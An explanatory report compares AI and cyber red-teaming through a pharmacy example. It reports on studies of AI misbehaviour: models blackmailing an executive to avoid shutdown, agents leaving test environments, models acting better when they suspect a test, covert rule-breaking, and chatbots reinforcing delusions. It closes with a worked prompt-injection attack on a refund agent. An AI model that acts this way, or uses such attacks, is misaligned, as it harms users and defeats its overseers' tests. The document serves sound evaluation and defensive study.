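Such conversations are rare but involve many people. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07 per cent of users in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15 per cent have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15 per cent would be about 1.2 million people. These figures don't show that the chatbot made anyone ill. *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) reports that 61 per cent of the "AI psychosis" cases at one large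 medical centre were people having their first psychotic episode. That suggests people having a first episode most need protection, although some might have fallen ill without a chatbot.

A tester with no clinical training may look for the wrong thing. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines conversations from people who reported harm, and finds that chatbots frequently acknowledged suicidal or violent thoughts. Acknowledging such thoughts can help, because patients often benefit from talking about them, but indulging them may make things worse. A filter that looks for the word "suicide" can't distinguish the two. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) gives an example of a model treating self-harm as meaningful because the user's delusion gives it a purpose. The reply sounds kind, so an untrained tester might well pass it.

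*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot safety test built around clinical knowledge. Twelve clinicians wrote 106 scenarios about users aged 13 to 17 and helped draw up 22 criteria for a safe reply. A language model played the teenager. At certain points, such as when the chatbot suggested talking to a parent, the researchers copied the conversation and had the teenager accept the suggestion in one copy and reject it in another. They did this to see how much the chatbot's safety depended on the teenager's reaction.

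Across 32,555 conversations with 18 chatbots, the failure rate on these criteria was 43.3 per cent. It fell to 24.9 per cent when the chatbot had an instruction that gave the user's age and told it to focus on safety. The instruction cut failures on emotional dependence from 54 to 15 per cent, but failures to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk stayed at 52 per cent. Without the instruction, failures on diagnosis, medication and substance misuse rose by 10 to 12 percentage points after the teenager pushed back against a refusal, so a tester who stopped at the first refusal would have missed these extra failures.

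The length of a conversation also matters. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used real conversations from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm. It gave each model a conversation up to one of the user's messages and scored the model's next reply. Adding 350 earlier messages raised the rate at which models failed to discourage self-harm from 30.0 to 41.1 per cent. However, the model's own replies never became part of the conversation, so the test can't show whether a better answer early on would have kept the conversation from getting worse.

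The most encouraging results come from Transluce, a research organisation that simulated more than 50,000 conversations with 77 model variants in 2026. The newest models tested reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2 to 36 per cent of conversations, compared with 69 to 82 per cent for GPT-4o, Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. They almost never endorsed suicide, though some would still help with creative writing that appeared to be about the user's own death. These results are compatible with the high failure rates in *SAFE-Teen*. The improvement was greatest for users in obvious crisis, whereas many of the simulated teenagers in *SAFE-Teen* only hinted at their trouble. *SAFE-Teen* also counted late or missing help as a failure.

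### Who decides what counts as harm

In an ordinary security test, the organization being tested can decide what matters because it owns the database at risk and will bear much of the loss. But a chatbot can harm people who had no part in planning the test, and experts don't always agree about that harm. OpenAI consulted more than 170 clinicians, and those who scored the same replies agreed only 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

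The company measured its progress against definitions it had written itself. On a set of difficult mental health conversations, its automated scoring rated the new version of GPT-5 as 92 per cent compliant, up from 27 per cent for the previous version. Clinicians found 39 per cent fewer undesired replies from the new version than from the older GPT-4o. The two comparisons use different baselines, so their results can't be compared directly. The clinicians' result is probably the better guide for an outsider because it depends less on the company's scoring software.

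*Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, a 2025 report from the research institute Data & Society and the non-profit AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, addresses who should write such definitions. Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues drew on 26 interviews and observed three public events, including the 2023 DEF CON contest, which the Alliance had helped to host. They argue that a technology company's employees should not decide alone what an AI system may do. They also criticize companies for inviting the public to test systems only after building them, when participants can report a bad answer but have no say in whether the product should exist.

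People outside the company will also disagree about what a model should do. In February 2024 Google's Gemini produced historically absurd pictures of Nazi-era German soldiers of several races because Google had been adding terms for diversity to users' requests. Google was trying to reduce bias so that, for example, not every picture of a chief executive showed a white man. The public argued about what the model should have done. Singh and colleagues accept that people will have such conflicts and want them to do so openly. A developer would still have to choose which answer to train, but outsiders could at least see who made the choice and why.

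People affected by a harm can also devise tests that others might not think of. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, recruited 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul, a group that many employers and families regard as inferior. One participant, a private tutor, had heard that parents in one area wanted tutors only from prestigious universities. The tutor asked a model to play such a parent gossiping after an interview. The participants rated 52 of their 82 attempts as successful. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how many of the successful attempts an outsider would have missed.

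Sinha and colleagues advise cyber teams to consult psychologists or sociologists about psychological and social harms. That is sensible, but experts can't always stand in for users. Ren and colleagues interviewed a tester who worked on a therapy chatbot in China, for which psychologists had provided guidance. The psychologists' standard questionnaires were sound, but users were often confused or dissatisfied when an AI sent them. The pharmacy would need to involve both a pharmacist and some patients.

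### Dangerous help

For testing weapons risks, the SEI's team recommends chemists and virologists. A chemist can judge whether a model's account of a nerve agent is correct, but the developer also has to find out how much the model could help someone determined to misuse it. To do this, testers use capability elicitation: they remove the model's safeguards, give it suitable tools, improve their prompts and let it try repeatedly. If it still fails, they have some evidence that it lacks the ability, although a more skilled team might have got better results.

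Test results therefore depend on which version of a model is tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as two configurations of one model. Fable has extra safeguards that stop it from performing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. A test of Fable shows what an ordinary customer can get from the model, but it could badly underestimate what someone could do after defeating the safeguards.

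Even an impressive answer from a model may add little to what a search engine provides. Researchers can check this with an uplift study, which compares people who have a model's help with people who don't. In a trial OpenAI published in January 2024, 50 biology experts and 50 students worked on tasks involved in creating a biological threat. Half had only the internet, and half also had GPT-4. On a ten-point accuracy scale, those with GPT-4 scored higher on average, by 0.88 points among experts and 0.25 among students. Neither difference was statistically significant, so chance could explain both.

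Producing written answers is much easier than making a working weapon. In the summer of 2025, another trial had 153 novices work in a real laboratory. About 5 per cent of those with language models completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with about 7 per cent of those with only the internet. So few people finished that a modest benefit from the models would have been hard to detect. Both trials also used models that are now out of date. This is a general problem with the method, because recruiting and training volunteers takes months, and the developer may have released a much stronger model by the time the results are ready.

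Developers use such evidence to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, meaning a level of ability at which they have promised to add safeguards or stop. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also reaches that threshold if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal.

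GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the Critical level. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out critical capabilities after internal tests and expert assessments. This standard is cautious because the developer must act on its doubts before anyone has proved the danger. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* then explained that only a group of testers would initially be able to use the model for the most advanced cybersecurity work. In September, OpenAI (2026) released Astra and confirmed the Critical rating in its system card, the document that describes a model's tests and risks.

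A cyber red team usually reports its findings and lets the host organization decide afterwards what to do. A threshold set in advance makes it harder for a developer to bend that decision in its own favor, because the developer commits before it knows how much money a launch might bring. But OpenAI wrote its own threshold, ran the tests and judged whether its safeguards were good enough. Its April 2025 framework required it to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, and no outside authority had to agree that it had done so.

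### Misjudged purpose

A model that refused every question about cybersecurity would not help criminals, but it would also be useless to the people who defend networks. Suppose the pharmacy's technician asks how to find out which services its web server exposes. An attacker might ask the same question, and both need a port scanner. Most people who ask for one are developers, students and defenders, according to *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* by Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026). They work for Scale AI, which sells this kind of testing to AI developers, companies and public bodies.

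Scale's method scores each conversation twice, once for the request and once for how much closer the reply brought the user to causing harm. Graders score the request without seeing the reply, because a dangerous reply can make an innocent question look sinister. The second score depends on what the user would still have to supply. Working code brings a user closer to harm than an explanation of an attack does, because the user only has to find a target and doesn't have to write the code.

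The two scores determine how serious a finding is. If the user has named a victim, the model fails as soon as it describes a method. If the user wants to protect a system, the model can explain much more, but it may still fail if it provides working attack code. Graders also score the whole conversation, since an attacker can ask for a tool in several harmless-looking pieces. Refusing a legitimate request is also a failure. To check for this, Scale's testers phrase requests on the same topic in four ways and see whether the model becomes more cautious as the risk increases.

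These rules leave the model few acceptable responses in some cases. Scale rates a working scanner as a medium-severity finding even when the user asked to check their own code. But the technician may need a working scanner, not just an explanation of scanning, to find the pharmacy's outdated server.

In September 2026, Scale tested six models with 1,849 misuse prompts. A language model judged each reply and marked it as a violation if it was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on. The leading open model gave violating replies to 44 per cent of the prompts. Every closed frontier model stayed under 16 per cent, and the best two stayed under 1 per cent.

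The difference is large enough to matter to anyone choosing a model, but the percentages count only harmful answers, and Oathout and colleagues recommend measuring needless refusals too. A model that refused everything would have scored zero, the best possible result. Each prompt was also a single message, so the test did not cover attackers who split a task across several messages. Scale also sells red-teaming, so it benefits when readers conclude that models need more of it.

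Developers have begun to report both kinds of error. OpenAI's *Safety overview* describes GPT-6 Astra as better than its predecessor at both handling unsafe requests and avoiding unnecessary refusals. Anthropic tries to reduce the harm from mistakes. According to *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's safeguards send many flagged questions about cybersecurity and biology to less capable models, and teams with legitimate work can apply for verification. Professional red teams are among those who would need it. The pharmacy's technician, who has one server to check and no security team, would probably give up or download a model without such safeguards.

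### When the model may be the adversary

In the other failures, the model is a tool that works badly or serves the wrong person. A misaligned model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Sinha and colleagues note that this differs greatly from the usual threat models in security, because the software becomes the adversary. They suggest a parallel with insider threats, such as employees who steal from their employer.

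The parallel is useful up to a point. A dishonest pharmacist already has a password and knows where the valuable records are. Security teams therefore give staff only the access they need, require a second person to approve risky actions, and keep logs that staff can't alter. The pharmacy can apply the same controls to an AI agent without deciding whether it has bad intentions, because they also limit the damage from honest mistakes.

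Other precautions against insiders don't carry over. An employer can check someone's criminal record or notice that a bitter employee has started copying files at night. A model has no debts or grudges to investigate, and the threat of prison doesn't deter it. A second signature helps in a pharmacy because two pharmacists are unlikely to turn dishonest on the same day. But copies of a model share the same training and may share the same fault, so the second signature should come from a person, or at least from a model with different training.

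Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment* placed 16 models from several developers in fictional companies. In one scenario, a model with access to the company's email learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail the executive in 96 per cent of runs. The researchers had deliberately left the model few other ways to avoid being replaced, so this figure is not an estimate of how often it would blackmail anyone in an ordinary office. The result does show that a model given a harmless job can still behave harmfully.

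More recent assessments are reassuring on average. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5* reports a low level of misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5. The measure includes both deception and cooperation with a user's misuse, so it covers the equivalents of an employee who acts alone and one who takes a bribe. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives a rating of very low for the alignment risk from Fable 5, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.

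An average can hide rare failures, however. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs for agents that had left their test environments and found six such runs, or about one in 23,500. Someone reading 1,000 of the runs at random would have had about a 4 per cent chance of seeing any of the six. For uncertain behaviour like this, the SEI's team recommends varying the conditions of a test as well as randomising it. Varying the conditions would probably have helped more than reading extra transcripts, because the six runs depended on an internet connection that nobody had meant to provide.

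### Models that recognise a test

An AI safety tester can put a model through the same temptation a thousand times and read what it writes as it reasons, which an employer cannot do with a member of staff under suspicion. But this works only if the model behaves in the test as it would elsewhere. Security teams keep some tests secret from the defenders for the same reason, since people may also act differently when they know they are being tested.

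In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts and asked which came from tests and which from real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. People scored 0.92. The models did better on transcripts of agents than on ordinary chats, which is unfortunate because agents can do more damage.

Recognition can change the result. In one version of the blackmail study, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test before it acted. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it concluded that it was being tested. If a model recognises a share *a* of its tests, the measured rate of bad behaviour is:

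measured rate = *a* × rate when it suspects a test + (1 − *a*) × rate when it does not

With those two rates, a model that recognised 90 per cent of its tests as tests would misbehave in about 11 per cent of them. It would misbehave five times as often in situations it took to be real. Running more trials would make the tester's estimate more precise, but would not bring it closer to that higher rate.

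The calculation assumes that suspicion causes the better behaviour, and the blackmail study alone can't establish that. An experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research in September 2025 provides better evidence. They trained OpenAI's o3 to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information, and the rate of these actions in their tests fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent. But the trained model also mentioned more often that it might be in a test. Covert actions became less common when the researchers altered its written reasoning to strengthen that suspicion, and more common when they removed it. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear outside tests.

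By February 2026, the problem had disrupted an outside assessment. Apollo examined early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 and found no new kinds of flagrant misalignment, but the model wrote so often that it was being tested that Apollo declined to give a formal verdict. Apollo thought it could learn little about the model's alignment without many more experiments.

Suspicion can also make behaviour worse, as Anthropic's simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident suggested. A tester therefore can't assume that every result is too favourable and adjust it by a fixed amount.

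More realistic tests should be harder for a model to recognise. Transluce used anonymised information from OpenAI and Anthropic about how people talk to chatbots to make its simulated users more convincing. Testers can also search a model's reasoning for remarks about being tested, and report results with and without the runs that contain them. Neither step is certain to work, since a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. A developer would therefore have to keep monitoring the model after release, when at least some of the situations it encounters are real.

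### Protecting the testers

People who test for these failures have to read the results, which can be disturbing. Sinha and colleagues advise cyber teams to limit their exposure to such material and to provide recovery services. Conventional penetration testers rarely need either, because the flaws they look for, such as outdated web servers, aren't upsetting.

The best evidence of lasting harm comes from content moderators, who review material that users post online. Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *I've Seen Enough*, studied 166 moderators outside the United States and a smaller group within it. About 26 per cent had symptoms suggesting post-traumatic stress disorder, and 42 to 49 per cent had symptoms suggesting depression. Moderators who thought poorly of their workplace's culture tended to be more depressed, so cutting the hours spent on horrible material may not be enough. These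 rates can't be applied directly to someone who types prompts into a chatbot, because moderators may see thousands of real images of abuse.

Red-teaming may be harder in one respect, because the tester has to play the villain. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which people gave electric shocks to a virtual woman. They knew she wasn't real but still showed physical signs of stress, even when she communicated only by text. Pendse and colleagues suggest that red teams borrow protective habits from actors, therapists and conflict photographers as well as from moderators.

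*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) notes that little research has studied red-teamers directly, and it suggests content warnings, breaks and a free choice of topics. Ganguli and colleagues report that the crowdworkers in the 2022 Anthropic study, who received warnings and were paid for their time rather than by quota, generally enjoyed the work. Conditions are often worse elsewhere. Most of the companies that Ren and colleagues heard about in China gave testers no formal psychological support. One tester said that managers had gradually moved the job of checking AI-generated pornography from men to women, whom they considered less likely to resign.

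The Korean study is the clearest warning because its researchers took unusual care. They excluded seven applicants who showed signs of possible trauma, watched for distress, and let anyone stop with full pay. Still, distress rose sharply during a 45-minute session in which participants provoked insults about their own education, and five of the 20 had reactions that worried the researchers. Yet participants felt they were protecting others like themselves, and 14 thought the session was too short. A team leader who waits for testers to ask for a break may therefore wait too long, and should set the limit before they start.

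## Whether AI red-teaming should become a branch of cyber red-teaming

A business can hire a security firm, an AI testing firm or both to test its new AI assistant by attacking it. In their September 2025 position paper, *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha and colleagues argue that the two kinds of testing should not be separate trades. They call AI red-teaming a "domain-specific evolution" of cyber red-teaming, which would make it a speciality within security, like testing cloud services.

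The argument rests on four premises:

1. Attackers take the weakest route into a system, whether it runs through an AI model or through ordinary software.
2. Red teams exist to imitate attackers, so a team that tests only the model, or only the ordinary software, does the job badly.
3. AI flaws are not so different in kind from software flaws that security's methods stop working on them.
4. Extending security's existing institutions is easier, faster and cheaper than building new ones for AI.

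Security teams could recruit AI experts, or AI teams could recruit security experts, and Sinha and colleagues expect the merger to take time. Under this plan, AI testers would continue their work but use cybersecurity's rules, disclosure bodies and tools.

### Attackers and the weakest route

The first premise is well supported wherever there is an attacker. The phishing study by Apruzzese and colleagues found criminals using decades-old tricks against machine learning. AI products also contain ordinary weaknesses. The video application that Microsoft's red team broke into was vulnerable because it used an outdated copy of FFmpeg, a common video-processing program. Attackers can also get forbidden output from a model by conventional means. In a lawsuit that became public in January 2025, Microsoft accused a group of using customers' stolen credentials to reach its AI service and generate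 harmful images. An AI safety team would treat the images as its problem, but a security team would be better at working out how the credentials leaked.

The premise doesn't apply to harm without an attacker. If the pharmacy's assistant encourages a customer's delusions, the customer isn't trying to break into anything. Sinha and colleagues advise consulting psychologists, which brings such harm within a test's scope but gives the team nobody to imitate. Their paper calls imitating adversaries "the defining feature of red-teaming", so by its definition a search for bad advice to honest customers isn't red-teaming. The SEI's team could leave this work out of the merger or adopt a looser definition, but the paper does neither. A misaligned model would be an opponent, but nobody has a long record of such a model's attacks to copy.

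### One team or two

The second premise shows that both the model and the software around it need testing, but not that the same team has to test them. Auditors and fire inspectors, for example, can both examine a bank while belonging to separate professions.

The best reason for a single team is that flaws can combine. Sinha and colleagues point out that individually safe parts can form a vulnerable system, and that the right controls can make a secure system out of insecure parts. Two teams that write separate reports will miss a combined flaw unless someone reads both and sees how the findings fit together. But a large company could solve this by having its teams meet halfway through a test, and it might get deeper work from specialists who stay in their own fields. A small pharmacy can probably afford only one test, so it would have to choose between a mixed team and a partial test.

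Nobody seems to have compared the two arrangements directly. A fair trial would give the same product to one mixed team and to two separate teams with the same total hours, then compare what they found. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* reports no such trial. Its evidence is a review of 168 papers, which shows gaps in published work. Microsoft's merged team has found flaws of both kinds, but it is unknown what separate teams would have found in the same products.

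### Are AI flaws different in kind?

Sinha and colleagues also describe the view they oppose, which is that AI and ordinary software differ in kind, so red-teams for each should concentrate on its own problems. Supporters of this view want separate centres for disclosing AI flaws and separate bounty programmes with their own rules. They also fear that cybersecurity's structure would be wrong for a fast-changing field and would hold it back.

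For this last fear, the paper cites Julie Peterson (2025), a marketing manager at TrojAI, which sells AI security. Writing in the Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Red Teaming*, she calls it "inadequate and potentially dangerous" to make existing IT or security teams handle AI risks. She points out that language models behave differently depending on context, that harm can arise without a mistake in the code, and that ordinary scanners can't detect biased output. Testers therefore need to know about language and psychology, and some good testers used to be artists or writers.

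These are good reasons to hire different people, but they don't require a separate profession. The dedicated team that Peterson recommends includes security professionals with AI expertise, and she tells it to use ATLAS, which MITRE modelled on its catalogue for conventional attacks. The SEI would probably approve of that team. Her example that conventional CVE databases don't capture prompt injection is weak, because the companion CWE list already has an entry for it. Her employer also benefits if customers think their existing security teams aren't good enough.

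The SEI replies that even if the systems differ in kind, their vulnerabilities do not, because attackers don't distinguish an AI problem from a software problem. This doesn't follow, because vulnerabilities that are interchangeable to an attacker can still require different defenses. A thief may not care whether he robs a shop through a software bug or a bribed clerk, but the shop needs different methods to find and prevent each.

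The paper gives better answers elsewhere, where it names three properties that set AI apart. Security has already dealt with something like two of them. The first is that AI works in areas, such as vision and language, where ordinary software does poorly. When cars came to depend on communication networks, researchers built simulators to measure how likely an attack on the network was to cause a collision, and testers could develop similar tools for AI. The second is that it is hard to tell how a model reaches its output. Security testers have the same difficulty with commercial programs whose source code they cannot see.

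The third property is harder to match. AI models succeed and fail in ways people don't predict, whereas common software flaws tend to come from isolated mistakes, such as a badly set permission. For this problem, Sinha and colleagues offer only the advice to test for rare failures. Security's methods also offer little help with disputed medical advice, where there is no agreed policy to break.

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) defines the two fields separately but notes that a security breach can cause a safety failure and vice versa. This suggests a compromise in which the same people work on both safety and security but treat them as distinct questions. The team would then need only one investigation if someone planted a sentence that changed the dose in a drug leaflet.

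### Old institutions and new ones

Sinha and colleagues base the fourth premise on history. They say that cyber red-teaming adapted to the internet, cloud services and connected devices, so it can adapt to AI. They cite a retrospective on the Morris worm, a guide to cloud security and a survey of security problems in connected devices. None of these compares cyber red-teaming's record with what a separate institution would have cost or achieved.

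The response to the Morris worm, a program that spread from machine to machine in 1988 and disrupted much of the early internet, partly supports the other side. The US Defense Department's research agency funded a new institution, the CERT Coordination Center, at the SEI itself. Cloud computing also led to new organisations, including the Cloud Security Alliance. Manufacturers of connected devices, however, ignored sound security advice. Experts had warned about factory-set passwords for years before the Mirai malware used them in 2016 to take over hundreds of thousands of cameras, routers and similar devices.

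So security has often absorbed a new technology by founding specialised bodies that share its vocabulary and cooperate with the older ones. The reporting website that Longpre and colleagues built for AI flaws fits this pattern, because it can send reports to the CERT Coordination Center. The fourth premise is therefore convincing for disclosure, where coordinators and numbering systems already exist. It is much less convincing for biased advice or emotional dependence, because security has no existing institution to extend to these problems.

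### Questioning the whole project

Majumdar and colleagues think that both practices start too late. They see red-teaming as critical thinking about a whole project, with simulated attacks as only one part. They cite *Ipcha Mistabra* ("the opposite side"), a unit that Israeli intelligence set up after the 1973 Yom Kippur War to argue against prevailing assumptions, and a school in Fort Leavenworth where the US Army later taught officers to challenge plans. They complain that cybersecurity reduced this practice to an adversarial exercise and that AI teams then narrowed it further.

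They divide the life of an AI system into seven stages, each with its own questions. At the pharmacy, a red team of this kind might ask:

| Stage | Question about the assistant |
|---|---|
| Inception | What must it never do, and would a simpler tool be enough? |
| Design | How does it tell a customer that it is unsure? |
| Data | Which patients are missing from its training examples? |
| Development | Could someone tamper with a software library it depends on? |
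| Deployment | Can the pharmacy go back to the previous version if an update fails? |
| Maintenance | Who would notice if its answers slowly got worse? |
| Retirement | What happens to the old conversations, and which staff still rely on it? |

Majumdar and colleagues call this work "macro-level" red-teaming and the testing of the model "micro-level". They want findings from each level to inform the other. If the model often invents doses, for instance, the pharmacy should reconsider whether it needs a person to check every answer. They add a "meta" level for problems that arise only when people, models and other software interact over time.

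The proposal addresses the decision to build the system, which all four of the SEI's premises leave out. Questions at that stage also cause little disruption. The testers in China whom Ren and colleagues interviewed met resistance largely because they found serious problems after the software was finished.

But a definition this broad makes it hard to say what red-teaming leaves out. Companies already have privacy reviews, quality assurance and legal checks, and a pharmacy that calls all of them red-teaming may never test whether an attacker could break in. Military thinking exercises and simulated intrusions may be two useful practices that share a name. Majumdar and colleagues propose a framework but don't report results from any company using it. They are more cautious than the SEI about the third premise. They urge AI teams to use cybersecurity's decades of experience, but concede in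 their conclusion that its practices may not transfer, because AI behaves probabilistically and depends so much on its social setting.

### What governments did with the word "safety"

According to a commentary in the trade publication SecurityBrief, what a company calls red-teaming affects what it tests. If the company calls it "security-only", it will staff and measure the work as security, and may neglect biased treatment or deceptive persuasion. If it calls everything "safety" and ignores how attackers think, its chatbot may fall to the "first halfway-competent jailbreak". The commentary suggests treating red-teaming as a security method that serves safety goals.

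In February 2025, the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government announced the change at the Munich Security Conference, along with a new team on criminal misuse. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, the technology secretary said the new name reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse (Kyle, 2025).

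"Security" here means protection from crime and threats to the nation, which is much broader than computer security. It also doesn't exclude misalignment. A ministerial statement from the same day as the letter, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious people. The name change is therefore poor evidence that the British government has adopted the SEI's position.

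The institute's change of name gives some support to SecurityBrief's warning. Fortune (2025) reported that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, although its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had concentrated on security from the start. According to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Kyle also insisted that the institute's work "won't change". Critics, including Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, were not reassured. The government announced the new name and described the scope at the same time, so nobody can say that the name caused the narrower scope. But a tester who wanted help with an assistant that gives weaker pain relief to people with foreign-sounding names would now have to look elsewhere.

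In June 2025 the US AI Safety Institute also dropped "safety" from its name, becoming the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but it has continued to work on safety. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (2026) announces a joint effort to make adversarial tests of safety, security and robustness more systematic and easier to repeat. The company compares these tests to checking a car's airbags and brakes, which have to work whether a crash is accidental or deliberate.

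### Standards and qualifications

International standards bodies have started to define AI red-teaming, mainly as a form of software testing. ISS's *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7*, a listing by Serbia's standards institute, describes a planned specification for red-teaming all types of AI system. It will cover terms, planning, methods and reporting, and will follow an existing series of software-testing standards where appropriate. DIN's *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7*, a listing by the German standards body, shows that a joint group from the international committees on AI and on software engineering is responsible for the specification. The information security committee is not part of that group. The project began in April 2025 and was still at an early stage in March 2026.

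ISO also lists a companion specification for systems that generate text from written prompts. It treats safety as part of a product's quality and includes red-teaming among the ways to assess it. SmartCitiesWorld's *Singapore puts forward standard for testing genAI systems* defines red-teaming as ethical hackers simulating cyberattacks. That definition covers only a small part of what a test of text quality involves and could easily mislead a buyer.

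Professional qualifications fit the SEI's view better, because the main organisations that examine security staff are adding AI to what they already offer. *Best AI Security Certifications (2026), Compared by Role* (Korinchak, 2026) counts three large certification bodies that now run AI security exams, including CompTIA, which launched its exam in February 2026. *First ISC2 AI Security Certification Expected for Early 2027* (Poireault, 2026) reports that ISC2, another security body, is seeking 3,000 volunteers for a pilot exam and expects to offer its first AI security certification in early 2027. Adding exams is quicker than founding a new profession, as the fourth premise predicts. It is unclear whether the exams will produce people who can judge a chatbot's reply to a suicidal teenager.

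The names of qualifications can also mislead buyers. In July 2026 CREST, an industry body that accredits security firms, introduced a module for "AI-Enabled Penetration Testing". The module assesses whether firms use AI responsibly in their own penetration tests (Poireault, 2026, *New CREST AI Standards to Deliver AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation*). It therefore does not show whether a firm can attack a client's chatbot. The first ten firms joined in September (Poireault, 2026, *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation*). AI testing could copy the scheme's method of enforcement, which lets CREST use its existing complaints and disciplinary procedures against an accredited firm that breaks the rules.

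### Microsoft's outside alliance

Microsoft has kept its AI red team close to security while looking for expertise well beyond it. In July 2026 Siva Kumar announced the External Red Team Alliance (EXTRA), which includes gifts to 18 university laboratories on six continents, with no conditions on what they study. It also includes a network of specialists who can join Microsoft's tests when the company lacks the necessary knowledge of a language, culture, technical subject or type of attack.

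Some of the recipients aren't security researchers. NYU (2026) reports a gift of $25,000 to its Alignment Research Group, which studies longer-term concerns about highly capable AI. The University of Washington's Sociotechnical Safety Lab received the same amount (Pistorius, 2026, *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI safety initiative*). If every laboratory received that much, the total would be $450,000, a generous sum for a small research group but hardly enough to change how a whole field works.

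Siva Kumar justifies the alliance by comparing it with cybersecurity, where independent researchers routinely find risks that vendors miss. He applies security's way of organising outside help to harms that security teams don't normally study. His approach is close to what the SEI wants but gives more weight to people from other fields. The alliance is too new to show whether its members find more than Microsoft's own staff would, and Microsoft could stop paying these outside critics, even if its present gifts have no conditions.

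### A joint test of a refund agent

To see what a mixed team would do, suppose the pharmacy lets an AI agent handle its refund emails. The agent reads each message and any attachment, looks up the order, decides whether the customer deserves a refund and writes a reply. It can approve up to $150 by itself. A separate program makes the payment, and only to the card stored with the order.

**Scope.** The owner first asks whether the job needs AI, as Majumdar and colleagues would. About 40 refund emails arrive each day, and most concern cancelled orders that a simple web form could handle. The owner decides to build the form and keep the agent for the rest. The team then estimates the value of what the agent can reach and how likely someone is to exploit it, as the SEI advises. The agent can approve refunds on 1,500 recent orders averaging $40, so a thief could take at most $60,000. Customers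 could also lose their privacy or come to physical harm.

The wording of the testers' instructions matters too. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, gave an automated attacker 45 versions of real red-teaming instructions and produced 22,500 attacks on five models. Very broad and very specific descriptions of the risk led to more successful attacks than descriptions in between. Attacks also succeeded more often when the instructions included examples, and less often when they defined harm explicitly. The researchers deliberately varied the risk descriptions, but the examples and definitions came from the five original texts, so other differences between those texts may explain part of the effect attributed to them. The attackers were also AI agents, and people might respond differently.

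More generally, the study warns that a test's instructions limit the harms it can find. If the pharmacy asks only for "security flaws in the refund agent", nobody will check how the agent treats a customer in distress. The owner therefore asks testers to look for ways the agent could harm a patient, expose prescriptions or let someone steal money.

The team has two penetration testers, an AI tester and a pharmacist. The rules of engagement cover the website, the agent and the payment program, and the companies that supply them also consent. The testers use invented customers and their own payment cards.

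Using conventional attacks, the penetration testers find that a logged-in customer can change the card stored with someone else's order, because the website never checks who owns the order. This alone moves no money, since the agent must still approve any refund. They also notice that the agent's account can read the whole prescription database, although it needs only the orders. Peterson describes this mistake as giving an AI system more privileges than its user has. It can lead to a "confused deputy" attack, in which someone without access gets the system to use its access for them.

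The AI tester plants instructions in emails and attachments, trying 12 attack ideas ten times each. Eleven never work. The twelfth gets the agent to approve an undeserved refund in four of its ten trials. An AI team working alone might report an overall success rate of 3.3 per cent and add that the money can only go back to the customer who paid, so the worst outcome would seem to be that a dishonest customer gets a free bottle of vitamins.

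The team now combines both methods. It changes the stored card on 20 invented orders and sends the agent the successful kind of email about each. Eight refunds arrive on the tester's card. The payment program has worked as its engineer intended, but the engineer assumed that the stored card was the right one. A thief who hid ten such emails a day among the real ones could expect about $160 a day, or $4,800 in a month. The team also finds that nobody noticed the refunds, because the log contains only the agent's approvals, which look routine.

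The AI tester then tries to make the agent include another customer's prescription in a reply, and succeeds once in ten attempts. A security team alone would have known about the excessive access but not how an outsider could use it, while an AI team might have seen the leak without realising that every prescription was accessible.

The pharmacist also tests the agent without posing as an attacker, by writing emails that an honest customer might send. In one, a woman asks to cancel her insulin and get her money back because she "won't be needing it any more". The agent approves the refund and wishes her a pleasant weekend. She may have changed her treatment, or she may be in danger, and a pharmacist would have phoned her. Across ten versions of this email, the agent alerts the staff only twice. The refunds followed the pharmacy's rules, so neither searching for intruders nor trying a collection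 of jailbreaks would have revealed a problem.

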